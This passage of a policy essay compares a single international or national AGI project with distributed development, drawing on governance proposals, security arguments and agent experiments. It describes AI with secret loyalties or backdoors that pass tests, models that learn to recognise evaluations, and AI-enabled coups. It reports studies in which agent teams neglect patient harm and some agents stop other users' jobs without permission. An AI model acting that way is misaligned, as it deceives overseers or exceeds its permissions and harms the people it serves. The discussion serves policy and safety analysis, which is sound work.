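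A single project can set one threshold for pausing and keep to it. Separate companies find that harder. Anthropic's 2024 safety policy, for example, allowed it to lower its own safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. But Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a convincing safety case for models far beyond today's, and concludes that keeping to her rules would delay AGI. A government that had set up the project to beat China would be under great pressure to overrule the board. If the pause were long, she would tell China about it, preferably with evidence of the danger, and start negotiating a treaty, which is why the project also develops ways to verify one. A national project run this carefully could well lead to an international halt.

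### An international laboratory

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, exists because particle accelerators became too expensive for any single university or small country. The clusters of chips that train frontier models are also becoming too expensive for them, so people have proposed a "CERN for AI". *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of laboratory that the phrase can refer to: those that would build advanced AI, those that would apply AI to public goods such as clean energy and medicine, and those that would study how to understand and control it.

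In each case, member states would fund and run the laboratory together, and could share the results with all members or with everyone. One argument for sharing widely is that everyone bears some of the risk from AI. Supporters also think it may be easier to keep frontier development safe and secure inside one institution than across many. But setting up such a laboratory would not by itself stop companies or anyone else from developing frontier AI.

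*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) divides the idea between two institutions. An AI Safety Project, modelled on CERN, would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models for safety work. A Frontier AI Collaborative, closer to the vaccine alliance Gavi, would bring advanced AI to societies that could not otherwise get it. The Safety Project would depend on companies for access to their models, and it might draw researchers away from companies where they could do more good.

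If the laboratory built AGI itself, security would be a serious problem, because a spy could steal a model before anyone had made it safe. CERN doesn't have this problem because its physicists can publish what they find. Bostrom doubts that a laboratory with staff from all over the world could prevent such a theft or keep up with companies. These objections matter little for a laboratory that only does safety research, because it would have much less to hide and would not need to compete with companies to build AGI.

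### A consortium with exclusive rights

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), proposes a consortium that, unlike a CERN for AI, would be the only institution in the world legally allowed to develop advanced AI. Everyone else would have to stay below a limit on the computing power used in training, and member states would make cloud companies enforce it. Companies could still build narrow systems, for example to read medical scans or detect fraud. Countries that refused to join could not buy advanced chips.

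Some proponents of a single project argue that checking a model after training is too late, because it may become dangerous while it is still learning. They conclude that someone must be able to monitor every large training run and stop it. They also think that safer designs will usually be less capable and less profitable than unsafe ones, at least at first, and so would lose in a competitive market, whereas a monopoly could still use them.

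MAGIC would begin by trying to build models that were about as capable as the best existing ones but provably safe. If it succeeded, it would slowly move on to more capable models; otherwise it would stop and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough. The consortium would therefore need a formal guarantee of safety before going ahead, and its monopoly would keep anyone else from going ahead without one. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that they have little empirical evidence for the safer designs, so the wait could be long.

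All member states would share the benefits. The first benefits would probably be scientific, such as new medicines developed with narrow AI systems, and sharing these with one more country would cost almost nothing. If the consortium later built safe general-purpose systems, members would also share the economic gains from those.

The researchers would undergo strict background checks, work in isolated groups, risk prison if they disclosed secrets, and be unable to join a similar project after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a single secretive institution might make slower progress on safety than many independent groups, and they suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as a compromise. They also see a conflict between including every country and keeping secrets, so they propose letting many countries join the ban but having far fewer people do the most advanced research.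 They leave aside whether governments would agree.

### An allied partnership led by the United States

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and the leading Western companies, and considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable. The companies would build the AI with public and private money, most likely in the United States and under American security. The US government would make the decisions after telling or consulting its partners, who could withdraw if they objected. It would also get the most advanced capabilities first, as in the F-35 fighter programme, which has run late and over budget. Allies in that programme share the costs but have limited access to the technology.

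The partnership would grow in stages. A pilot project would order the next generation of chips and train one frontier model. If that went well, the partners would build larger clusters and then absorb the remaining private and national projects, perhaps by having chipmakers sell their best chips only to the partnership. The partnership would exclude other developers only at this late stage.

Belfield gives the United States several reasons not to go it alone. A cluster could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and allies would share the bill. Allies also make things an American project needs, including the Dutch machines that print the most advanced chips and the Taiwanese factories that use them. And an adversary has less reason to fear a surprise attack from a project whose leaders would first have to bring several governments and companies along. Belfield ranks the partnership against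 its rivals on seven properties, with 1 as the best:

| Property | Private companies | National project | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Free of harmful racing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The partnership ranks first on five properties and last on feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's own judgement, on questions where he says the field has no consensus. Several also depend on allies having real influence, but his partnership gives allies no vote.

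Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes giving allies votes. Its model is Intelsat, the organisation through which countries jointly owned a satellite network and voted roughly in proportion to their investment. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would contract one or more companies to do the work and ban all other frontier training in their territory.

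The United States would hold 52% of the votes, so it could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and whether to deploy it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. The United States would therefore need the support of at least five other founders, and any four of the other founders could block a major decision. The United States could also block one alone, because everyone else together would hold only 48% of the votes.

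The leaders of each founding country could also shut down the project's data centres with a kill switch, in case the United States tried to take them over. Countries outside the project that stopped training frontier models would get a share of the equity, cheap access to the AI and a promise that members would not use it to violate their sovereignty. Countries that kept training would lose all trade in AI.

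Forethought tentatively prefers this plan to a purely American project because it would limit American power somewhat, to private companies because a monopoly would leave more time for safety, and to a United Nations project because it is more feasible. It might still be slower and more bureaucratic than an American project. It would also speed AI up at first, because the project would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, to get far enough ahead that it could pause. If a competitor kept up anyway, the world would have reached dangerous AI sooner and gained no time for safety work.

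### A company that the whole world can invest in

Bostrom's Open Global Investment proposal would leave AGI development to one or more companies but encourage people and governments everywhere to buy shares in them. He is undecided between one company and several. In the single-company version, the host government, most likely the American one, could help the company win by letting it buy its competitors or by restricting their access to chips.

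The company's managers and shareholders would decide what to build, but the host government could forbid any model it considered unsafe. In return, the government would promise not to nationalise the company or tax it punitively. Shares would carry one, ten or a thousand votes, and the company could reserve those with more votes for its founders or for citizens of countries that accepted a common framework for responsible AI.

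Bostrom argues that the benefits of a project owned by shareholders worldwide would reach more people than those of an American national project, which would leave out the 95.8% of the world's population who live elsewhere. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. The coefficient is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide, and would be about 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else. The difference is small, and the comparison assumes that AGI shares would be distributed like other shares. Control could be much more concentrated than profit if founders held the shares that carry a thousand votes each.

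The proposal's main attraction is that it relies on existing property and company law, under which investors already know how to defend their rights. A treaty organisation could take years to set up. Wealthy and powerful people in many countries would also have a stake in the project's success, which should make them less inclined to seize or sabotage it. Bostrom describes the model as basically the status quo and says he does not hold it with a very high level of conviction.

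The proposal's weak point is that owning shares would not guarantee access to the AI itself. If Washington banned exports of the best AI, a Chinese fund could collect its dividends while China fell behind militarily. Bostrom accepts that shares would not persuade America's rivals to give up their own projects today, but he thinks shares might make those projects less urgent, and might be the deciding factor if everyone came to see racing as extremely dangerous.

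### An international halt

The Singularity Institute, renamed MIRI in 2013, wants nobody to build superintelligence for now. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which would govern the agreement through an Executive Council. Other powerful states could join the council later. People could keep using existing AI, and companies could keep developing specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

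The agreement would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested the same upper limit for MAGIC. The limit is low, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025, took about four times as many calculations. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

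The coalition would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer. Without such a ban, the limits on training would soon lose most of their effect, because better algorithms have been cutting the computing power needed for a given ability by about two-thirds every year. After five years at that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁴ calculations to train today would take about 4 × 10²¹, and a training run that small would not need approval. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no other way to make a long halt work.

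Scher and colleagues prefer a halt to a national or joint project because nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, and government or international control would not change that. A project run by careful people would still be building something they could not control. This argument is much less persuasive to someone who expects a well-run monopoly to solve alignment as it goes along. Scher and colleagues also object to pausing only briefly and having early AGI systems do the alignment research, because those systems may not be capable enough to solve the problem, and systems that are capable enough may be too dangerous to rely on.

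The halt has to be global to last. By one estimate, an American pause would give about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by the United States and China alone would probably give a couple of years. The council could lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a record of success over several years, experts agreed that the researchers' methods worked, and governments had strong controls against misuse. Another possible condition is that a single, globally monitored project takes development forward, so the halt could lead to something like MAGIC.

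Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their plan the world would lose some benefits of AI, the United States would give up its lead, and governments would gain powers they could abuse. They also wrote in late 2025 that the political will did not exist. Delay makes the plan harder to carry out. They warned that once a model can do much of the work of AI research, governments must control how people use models as well as how they train them. AI already does a growing share of that work, so a halt agreed now might need more intrusive controls than they drafted.

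### Restricted access in practice

A company can restrict its own AI without a treaty. In April 2026, Anthropic released a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. The aim was to let these organisations use it to secure their software. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

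For about two months, Anthropic alone decided who could use a dangerous capability, and the organisations it chose got a head start on everyone else. This centralised access to the model but not training, because Anthropic had no authority to stop a rival from building a similar one.

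## Power, security and error in a single project

While Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, its competitors remained free to match it. A merged project would have no such competitors, so a decision to withhold a dangerous model would remain in effect. So would a decision to reserve a useful model for the people in charge, or to use one that someone had wrongly judged safe.

### How a merger concentrates power

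If the US government merged the leading American AI companies into one project, they would no longer be rivals, and a good deal of outside scrutiny would be lost because most of the people who could spot a problem would work for the project. Forethought's comparison of one Western project with several points out that rival developers have the expertise to expose each other's wrongdoing and a commercial reason to do it. They also compete to convince customers that their AI serves the customer's interests and not the developer's.

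A single project has no competitor forcing it to sell its best models soon and cheaply, so it can sell an older model and keep the best one for itself. Outsiders then lose access to the best model. One reader of the comparison thought this hardly mattered, because capabilities spread anyway and people can wait a few years. Forethought replied that even a short period of massive power imbalance makes totalitarianism more likely.

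Finally, a single project becomes closely tied to the government. The president and senior officials have limited time, and five companies that share their attention each stay fairly independent. When one project gets all of their attention, it gains the use of the government's money, intelligence and legal powers, and the government gains the AI, which leaves neither in a good position to restrain the other.

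A dispute in 2026 gives some idea of the value of separation. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. In August, a federal judge in Northern California found the designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). But a month later, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic from military contracts (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

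The case is weak evidence that companies can restrain a government, since the Pentagon won on appeal and could buy from Anthropic's competitors in the meantime. But the refusal was public, and the Pentagon had to defend its response in court. Inside a merged project, the same disagreement would probably be between an official and a subordinate, and few people would hear of it.

Governments and developers can also become closely tied without a merger. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites reports that senior officials had held preliminary talks with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic about acquiring shares or sharing profits. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own half of each large AI company. The institute, a free-market think tank, opposes all of these arrangements. Five companies half-owned by the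 government would still compete for customers, but they would find it harder to refuse the government's requests.

Power over AI is already fairly concentrated, so a merger would increase concentration less than it would in an industry with hundreds of firms. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares the heads of the leading AI companies, who make hugely consequential decisions about releasing models, with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. Concentration is also not a catastrophe in itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts catastrophe has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail.

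### Secret loyalties and coups

The most detailed explanation concerns coups. People who seize power have always needed many soldiers to obey them and many officials to keep the state running, and a coup fails if enough of them refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of the people who might have refused.

A leader could try to do this openly, by replacing soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey the leader alone. Courts, legislators and the press would at least have a chance to object. They would have no warning if an AI system had a secret loyalty, which is a hidden bias towards the interests of its developers or some other small group. The system might give advice that subtly favours the group, or it might contain a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour.

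In such a coup, a few people with control over training might give a model a hidden loyalty to themselves. The model would behave normally in tests, so the government and the armed forces would adopt it. The project would also use it to help build the next model, so it could pass the loyalty on. By the time the group acted, its AI would be doing much of the state's work, and the group would no longer need people to carry out its orders.

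A merger makes nearly every step of a plot that relies on secretly loyal AI easier. Fewer independent experts could discover the loyalty, and no competitor has an AI strong enough to resist the plotters' AI. The project also has no commercial reason to share its best systems with people who might use them in defence. If several developers supplied the government, the plotters would have to corrupt several models or persuade the developers to collude. Forethought mentions one effect in the other direction, which is that a fierce race gives a chief executive a ready excuse to move fast and skip the checks that would have found a secret loyalty.

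The scenario depends on AI that can replace most of the people a coup needs, and on a loyalty that survives testing. A reply to *AI-enabled coups* on LessWrong argues that a higher risk of coups also means a higher risk of losing control of AI, which matters to people who worry mainly about misaligned AI and may see a human dictator as the lesser problem. People who use AI to seize power have to trust it with that power, and they can't easily use other people to keep it under control. If the AI turns out to have goals of its own, the coup will already have given it most of what it needs to take power itself.

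### The case for and against one Western project

Forethought presented its comparison as a rough research note. It uses "Western" to mean mostly American and "centralising" to mean that only one project does the pre-training. After weighing the effects on racing, theft and power, Forethought concludes that merging is probably bad overall because it would concentrate power. But it is more confident in the weaker claim that the answer is very unclear and nobody should be sure that merging would be good.

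A merger would presumably reduce racing between American companies, though teams inside one project can race too. Its effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling all American chips might lengthen the American lead, leaving more time for a pause.

But China might respond by merging its own projects, which could cancel the gain. The American project might not even speed up, because merged organisations tend to be more bureaucratic and fewer projects may produce fewer new ideas. China might also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan and its chip factories. And a longer lead might go unused if the government had justified the merger as a way to beat China.

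Forethought therefore expects the merger to do little to reduce the risk of AI takeover. It thinks regulation could control the worst racing between separate companies, and that competition would produce some improvements in safety. It concludes against merging because it expects the benefits to be small and the concentration of power to be extreme.

This conclusion depends heavily on how likely a takeover by misaligned AI is without a merger. Suppose that merging would remove a fifth of that risk but add five percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the takeover risk is 10%, merging removes two points and adds five, so it is a mistake. If the takeover risk is 50%, merging removes ten points and adds five, so it is worthwhile. Forethought puts the chance of doom from misalignment below 10%, which it says is lower than many people's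 estimates, and it has not modelled the trade-off. Readers who think a takeover is likely can accept most of its reasoning and still favour a merger.

It also lists other ways it could be wrong. Good enough security might be possible for one project but not for several. Governments might fail to regulate racing, or China might lack the chips to speed up. Somebody might design a single project that reliably shares access and resists coups, although Forethought had seen no convincing plan. Forethought thinks the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the choice between them. Both good versions require a competent US government, so a government that would run a single project badly would probably regulate several badly too.

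The definition of centralising also matters, because Forethought's conclusion counts against merging projects but not against central control of the rules. One critic objected that if regulators decide who may train which models and how, that is already centralisation. Forethought replied that this differs importantly from one project having sole control of the technology. Its suggestions for governing several projects include requiring them to get a central body's approval before training significantly more capable AI.

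Davidson, whose thinking was the original basis for the comparison, later moved somewhat towards favouring fewer projects. By then companies had released models that blatantly lied, and customers had complained but kept using them, which weakened the hope that the market would reward safety. He had also become more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also probably better than six. He doubted that a typical government project would do much better than the companies.

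### Fewer doors, bigger prize

A thief who copies a model's parameters can run it without the developer's safeguards. Theft would defeat much of the purpose of restricting who builds advanced AI, so security is one of the best arguments for a merger. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend than several projects, a bigger budget, and more help from the government's security agencies.

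One of Forethought's critics illustrated the point with made-up numbers. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of stealing the model from a single project. Against three companies with independent defences of the same quality, the attacker would have a 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%, chance of stealing at least one model. Dividing its effort among the three might reduce its chance against each to 33%, but its chance of at least one theft would still be 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. For three companies to be as safe as the one project, the chance against each would have to fall to about 21%. In practice, the companies' defences would also differ, and the attacker could target the weakest.

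The calculation assumes that one theft is as bad as three, which is about right if the worry is that terrorists will get a dangerous model. It also assumes that the single project is no more tempting a target than each company was before the merger. Forethought thinks it would be more tempting, because China would take a merger as a sign that the United States considers AGI decisive, and so might attack harder and earlier, before the project's defences were ready.

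A single project can still be a large target for spies. Three laboratories with 100 employees each have 300 people whom a spy could recruit or deceive. If the government merged them and then expanded the project to beat China, the project might employ 1,000. The F-35 fighter was a single programme, but many companies worked on it. According to *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, China stole many of its designs by targeting some of the less secure companies. An AGI project that relied on outside chip suppliers, data centres and contractors would have the same weakness.

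Another reader objected that the comparison looks at a single project and several projects at the same date, when the single project, with its pooled resources, would probably be further ahead. Suppose the merged project reaches some dangerous capability in two years, while separate companies would need three. At two years, the merged project looks like the more tempting target simply because its model is better. But a year later the companies will have equally tempting models, probably with weaker defences. At equal capability, the merged project should be harder to steal from. Having a year less to prepare is a real disadvantage of merging, but it is separate from the risk of theft.

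This objection seems largely right, and it strengthens the case for merging. The reply was that China might still be more motivated at equal capability, because a government that sees its rival merge everything into one project has more reason to think the rival wants to dominate. That is plausible if the merger is part of a race, but less so if the rival merges its companies for safety and says so convincingly. Another reader pointed out that a merged project might not be faster, since it could stop to investigate the first signs of trouble.

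The security case for a merger also depends on how well separate companies could be defended. Forethought estimated that the US government could bring between two and five projects up to the fourth of five commonly used security levels, and perhaps to the fifth, which is meant to withstand the most capable states. If so, a government could get most of a merger's security benefit by imposing strict standards on separate companies and helping them meet those standards. Forethought also expects the extra security of a single project to work better against weaker thieves than against China, which has the skill to overcome it and would have more reason to try.

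### Mistakes that nobody outside can catch

Suppose the project's safety team tests a new model, finds nothing wrong and recommends wider use, but the model has learned to recognise the tests. A rival laboratory with different tests might have found the same behaviour in its own models and published the result. In a single project, only its own staff can notice the problem, and they may all rely on the same tests.

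Davidson argued that one responsible developer could help everyone by finding an alignment method that works for more powerful systems, or by producing compelling evidence that ordinary training leads to AI that seeks power. He thought that closing four of the top five laboratories at random would make that evidence meaningfully less likely to appear. His critic replied that companies may not share an alignment method with their competitors, because it is valuable property. Even if they did, a careless developer could ignore the evidence of danger unless somebody had the authority to stop that developer. A single project would therefore be less likely than separate developers to discover a mistake, but better able to act on the discovery.

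A single project could keep some of this variety. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a separate team for each approach to alignment, since it isn't clear which, if any, will work. The teams would still depend on the same leaders for money and computing power, and leaders who favour one approach can deny them to the others.

Readers of the comparison disagreed about whether centralisation had held back nuclear fusion. In the 1960s, researchers were working on many reactor designs. Supporters of one, the tokamak, then argued for a single very large machine instead of many small experiments, and they won most of the government funding for about half a century. One reader thought this had kept better designs from being discovered. Another thought that fusion had to wait for better magnets, electronics and materials, and that its difficulty had led to centralisation rather than the reverse. A third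 answered that many of today's fusion companies use non-tokamak designs from the 1960s, which suggests that somebody could have pursued them sooner. No experiment can settle the disagreement, but the example does show that a central funder can keep backing one design for decades.

Central regulators can be slow to correct mistakes too. Cihon and colleagues, who studied international institutions, worry that a central AI body would be slow to set up and brittle afterwards. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Nineteen countries took eight months in 1947 to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. The 125 countries in the round of trade talks that began in 1986 took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. AI developers can release several generations of models in that time.

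Cihon and colleagues use "brittle" to mean that the qualities that make a central institution powerful and stable also make it hard to change. A company that wants to influence the rules needs to lobby only one body. The institution may keep to its original mission after the problem has changed, and if it fails publicly, governments may lose faith in better proposals too. A group of separate institutions fails completely only if they all fail at once.

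Separate institutions can also prolong a mistake. From 1987, the treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged manufacturers to replace ozone-damaging chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons. These are potent greenhouse gases, so the ozone treaty was worsening climate change, which a different treaty was meant to address, and no authority over both treaties could resolve the conflict. It took almost three decades to amend the ozone treaty.

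Cihon and colleagues conclude that brittleness depends more on design than on centralisation itself. Their remedies include periodic renegotiation and sunset clauses, which end a rule or an institution on a set date unless its members renew it. A sunset clause would suit an AI project better than most institutions, because a board that got its safety thresholds wrong would have to defend them regularly. But a clause that ended the whole project would be risky if it left powerful models with no clear owner. These examples also all come from bodies that make rules, and an organisation that also held the world's most capable AI would be much harder to close.

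### Whether the checks would hold

Every plan for a single project includes checks on its power. Forethought asks what would concretely stop the project from ignoring them once it became powerful enough, and the answer depends on the check.

Outside auditors need access to the models, which the project can refuse. They also need expertise, but most of the experts work for the project. If they use the project's own AI to examine its models, a secret loyalty in that AI could corrupt the audit as well. An audit body would therefore need its own staff and computing power, and preferably AI that the project had not trained. Congress could require this when it approved the merger, but adding it later would be much harder.

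American nuclear policy shows how hard it is to divide authority once one person holds it. Members of Congress have proposed laws to stop a president from ordering a nuclear first strike alone, most Americans are uncomfortable with the present arrangement, and some other nuclear powers require more than one person to decide. Yet the president still has sole authority, as Gibbons notes. An AI project that began with one person in charge might well stay that way.

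Staff can go public or refuse to cooperate. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a dissent channel that must resolve complaints, not just record them, with a representative who speaks for employees so they can stay anonymous. She also suggests that the law protect whistleblowers who reasonably believe that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely, which is easier to show than a "substantial and specific danger". These protections are worth having early on, but they become weaker as AI takes over the staff's work, because employees the project no longer needs have little power to slow it down.

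Having competing companies sell access to the project's models would be another check on its power. In the strictest version, the project does only pre-training and safety testing, and the law forbids it to lobby politicians or invest in the media, which would leave it fewer ways to use its power. But if the models run on the project's servers, it can cut the sellers off at any time.

For a world with several projects, Forethought suggests making the leader sell its rivals the parameters of models trained with a tenth of the computing power of its best one. A single project could similarly sell parameters to the companies that sell its AI. The companies could then keep using their copies whatever the project decided, but each copy would be another target for thieves. Sharing the parameters would therefore limit the project's power at the expense of some of the security that justified the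 merger. Releasing only older models limits the damage from a theft, but it also limits how well the companies could resist the project.

Most of these checks work best while the project still depends on other people for money, chips and labour. A government that wanted the checks to last would have to tie them to whatever the project will need longest, probably chips and electricity, which outsiders can withhold without the project's cooperation. The government would also have to act on early warnings, since a project that had already used its AI to secure its own supplies would have little reason to obey.

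Separate companies could create a similar problem if one pulled far ahead, because the government would then have a single dominant project that nobody had designed. Forethought thinks outside oversight, cheap access to the leader's models and the forced sale of older ones could make this very unlikely if governments carried them out well. Somebody would have to be strong enough to enforce these measures against the leader, so they would need to be in place before it pulled away.

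## How distributed development could be kept safe

Under distributed development, nobody has the authority to stop a careless developer. People who still expect it to be safe usually argue that more people can inspect the systems, that different designs are unlikely to fail at the same time, that rivals can keep each other in check, or that defenders can use AI as well as attackers can. Each argument depends on conditions that may not hold.

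### Many inspectors

Before releasing a model, developers attack it to find flaws, a practice called red-teaming. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post about what the technology non-profit Foresight Institute would like to fund, points out that the public often finds problems that a company's red team missed. It recommends opening models to outsiders earlier and paying people for flaws they find with AI. Clifton and colleagues propose recording every retraining and code change on a blockchain, so that no developer could secretly alter the record. They also propose a public record of AI accidents, since sharing such data has made aviation safer.

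Inspectors need access, enough understanding to recognise a problem, and somebody who will fix it. But wider access makes leaks more likely. Clifton and colleagues imagine an organisation that decides everything by vote and discovers a technique that might lead to AGI. It would have to describe the technique to its voters before they could decide whether to pursue it, and any of them could pass it on to somebody dangerous.

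When there are many inspectors, each may also assume that someone else will act, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found this in teams of AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. The study compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running the same model.

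One task was to write a program that decides whether to treat or discharge intensive-care patients who may have sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient and discharge cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less, but it could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost.

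With Claude Mythos Preview, the team caught a 59 percentage point smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the two least capable ones. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. Nobody could have predicted the team's behavior on one task from its results on the other, or from tests of the single agent alone.

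In the sepsis task, the teams were less likely than the single agent to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it harmed patients, and to try to fix the harm once they noticed it. Across the five models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team, and these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the difference. They explained much less of the gap in the news task. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to check for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with the power to change any agent's work, and have the manager write a safety specification for everyone.

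The experiment is only a loose analogy for separate companies and outside inspectors, because all the agents were Claude models working together on one job. It is still evidence against the assumption that more reviewers make a system safer. If a thousand volunteers examine an open-weight model, somebody needs to be responsible for acting on their findings. An independent safety institute could do this without owning any models, but it would need some power over the companies that own them.

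### Designs that fail differently

AI systems can contain one another's failures only if they don't all share the same flaw. Bostrom thought open development would make shared flaws more likely because more developers would build on the same code.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows how a group can do worse when its members make the same choice. Nine agents each chose between two services, one able to complete six jobs and the other two. If each agent independently has a 70% chance of picking the larger service, the group completes about 7.4 jobs on average. If all nine always make the same choice, with the same 70% chance, they complete either six jobs or two, for an average of 4.8. In the experiment, some groups received a single number for all nine agents to use in choosing, while in other groups each agent received a different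 number. Two of the models picked the larger service about as often in both conditions, but their groups wasted less capacity when the agents had different numbers.

Agents can also act alike without being told to. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), people and agents chose roads after receiving the same warning about other drivers. Of the 240 people, 129 had an average travel time under 60 minutes, but none of the agents did. The agents all ran on the same model, so the warning could prompt the same reaction in many of them, even when their past experiences differed.

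These mistakes only wasted time and capacity. The same uniformity would be much more serious if most hospitals and power companies relied on one model for their security, because a trick that worked against one of them would work against all of them. Diversity therefore requires several separately trained models and customers willing to spread their business among them. Few organisations are close to the frontier of AI development, which limits how much diversity a market can offer.

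### Balance among rivals

Rivals can restrain each other if none is strong enough to defeat the others, they are willing to act together against an aggressor, and defence doesn't take too many resources. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that an attempt to create a single dominant project could start a war, because a nuclear-armed rival might strike before the project succeeded. But the post accepts that a world with many powerful AI systems would face a constant risk of attempted takeovers. It argues only that people have explored such a world too little.

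*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested how well agents cooperate when each represents a different person. It used 77 scenarios in four settings to compare a single agent serving every user with a group of agents that each served one user.

In one setting, between four and sixteen researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result, while separate agents achieved 30% if they could message each other and 7% if they could not. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run.

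In another setting, agents arranged shared meals and trips, and one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the groups did. In the groups, the agent that placed the order was nearly always sent the request, but it often ordered before the message arrived.

Fairly simple rules fixed many of these failures. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 orders with software that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. The agents honoured the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% when the orders were rerun without the block. At a simulated clinic, three added instructions raised the Opus 5 groups' success rate at booking urgent patients from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for the single agent.

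This is closer to the situation of rival developers than *Aligning AI Teams* is, because the users wanted different things. It shows that agents pursuing reasonable goals can interfere with each other and do not automatically form an effective group. It is much weaker evidence on whether one developer is safer than several. None of the agents was trying to seize power. A single agent that sees every request also has an obvious advantage in dividing a budget, but it could harm every user at once if it were misaligned. The successful remedies still left each user with a separate agent, although someone needed enough control over the shared system to impose them.

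### A coalition that can check its members' work

David Dalrymple, who until recently directed Safeguarded AI, a £59 million British research programme, thinks well-aligned AI systems could cooperate to defend everyone else. His earlier plan kept powerful AI in a secure container, released only work that came with a proof, and relied on governments to make every major developer do the same. In *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he called that kind of coordination politically unworkable. He thinks China's large project to end its dependence on foreign chipmaking machines gives its leaders too much reason to keep going.

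Dalrymple now expects some AI systems to go rogue but many more to be well aligned. The aligned ones would have similar goals, so they could work together, while each rogue system would have its own goals. The aligned systems would exchange proofs so that they could rely on each other's work. For example, one might write an operating system and prove that it meets a security specification, and the others would check the proof. He wants power divided among five to thirty-one centres that differ in their instructions, cultures and model parameters, so that no single traitor could do much damage.

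A proof of this kind covers only the software, and does not show that the AI that wrote it has good intentions or will keep a promise next year. The coalition would need some other way to decide which members to trust with power.

The plan also depends on most capable systems being aligned. Dalrymple believes that models learn a general sense of good and bad from human writing, that the right training strengthens it, and that companies have a reason to provide this training because misaligned products do not sell. The last claim is doubtful, since customers have kept using models that blatantly lied. His evidence for the other two comes largely from his own conversations with models, and he admits that he cannot transfer it to anyone else. If models all learned to be good from the same writing, they could also share a blind spot.

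Dalrymple puts the chance of catastrophe below 5%. He expects the first useful proof tools at the end of 2027, which he considers too late for his original purpose. He still wants the United States and China to agree to restrict the most capable models to vetted organisations, so his plan combines many centres of power with central rules on access.

### Strengthening defence

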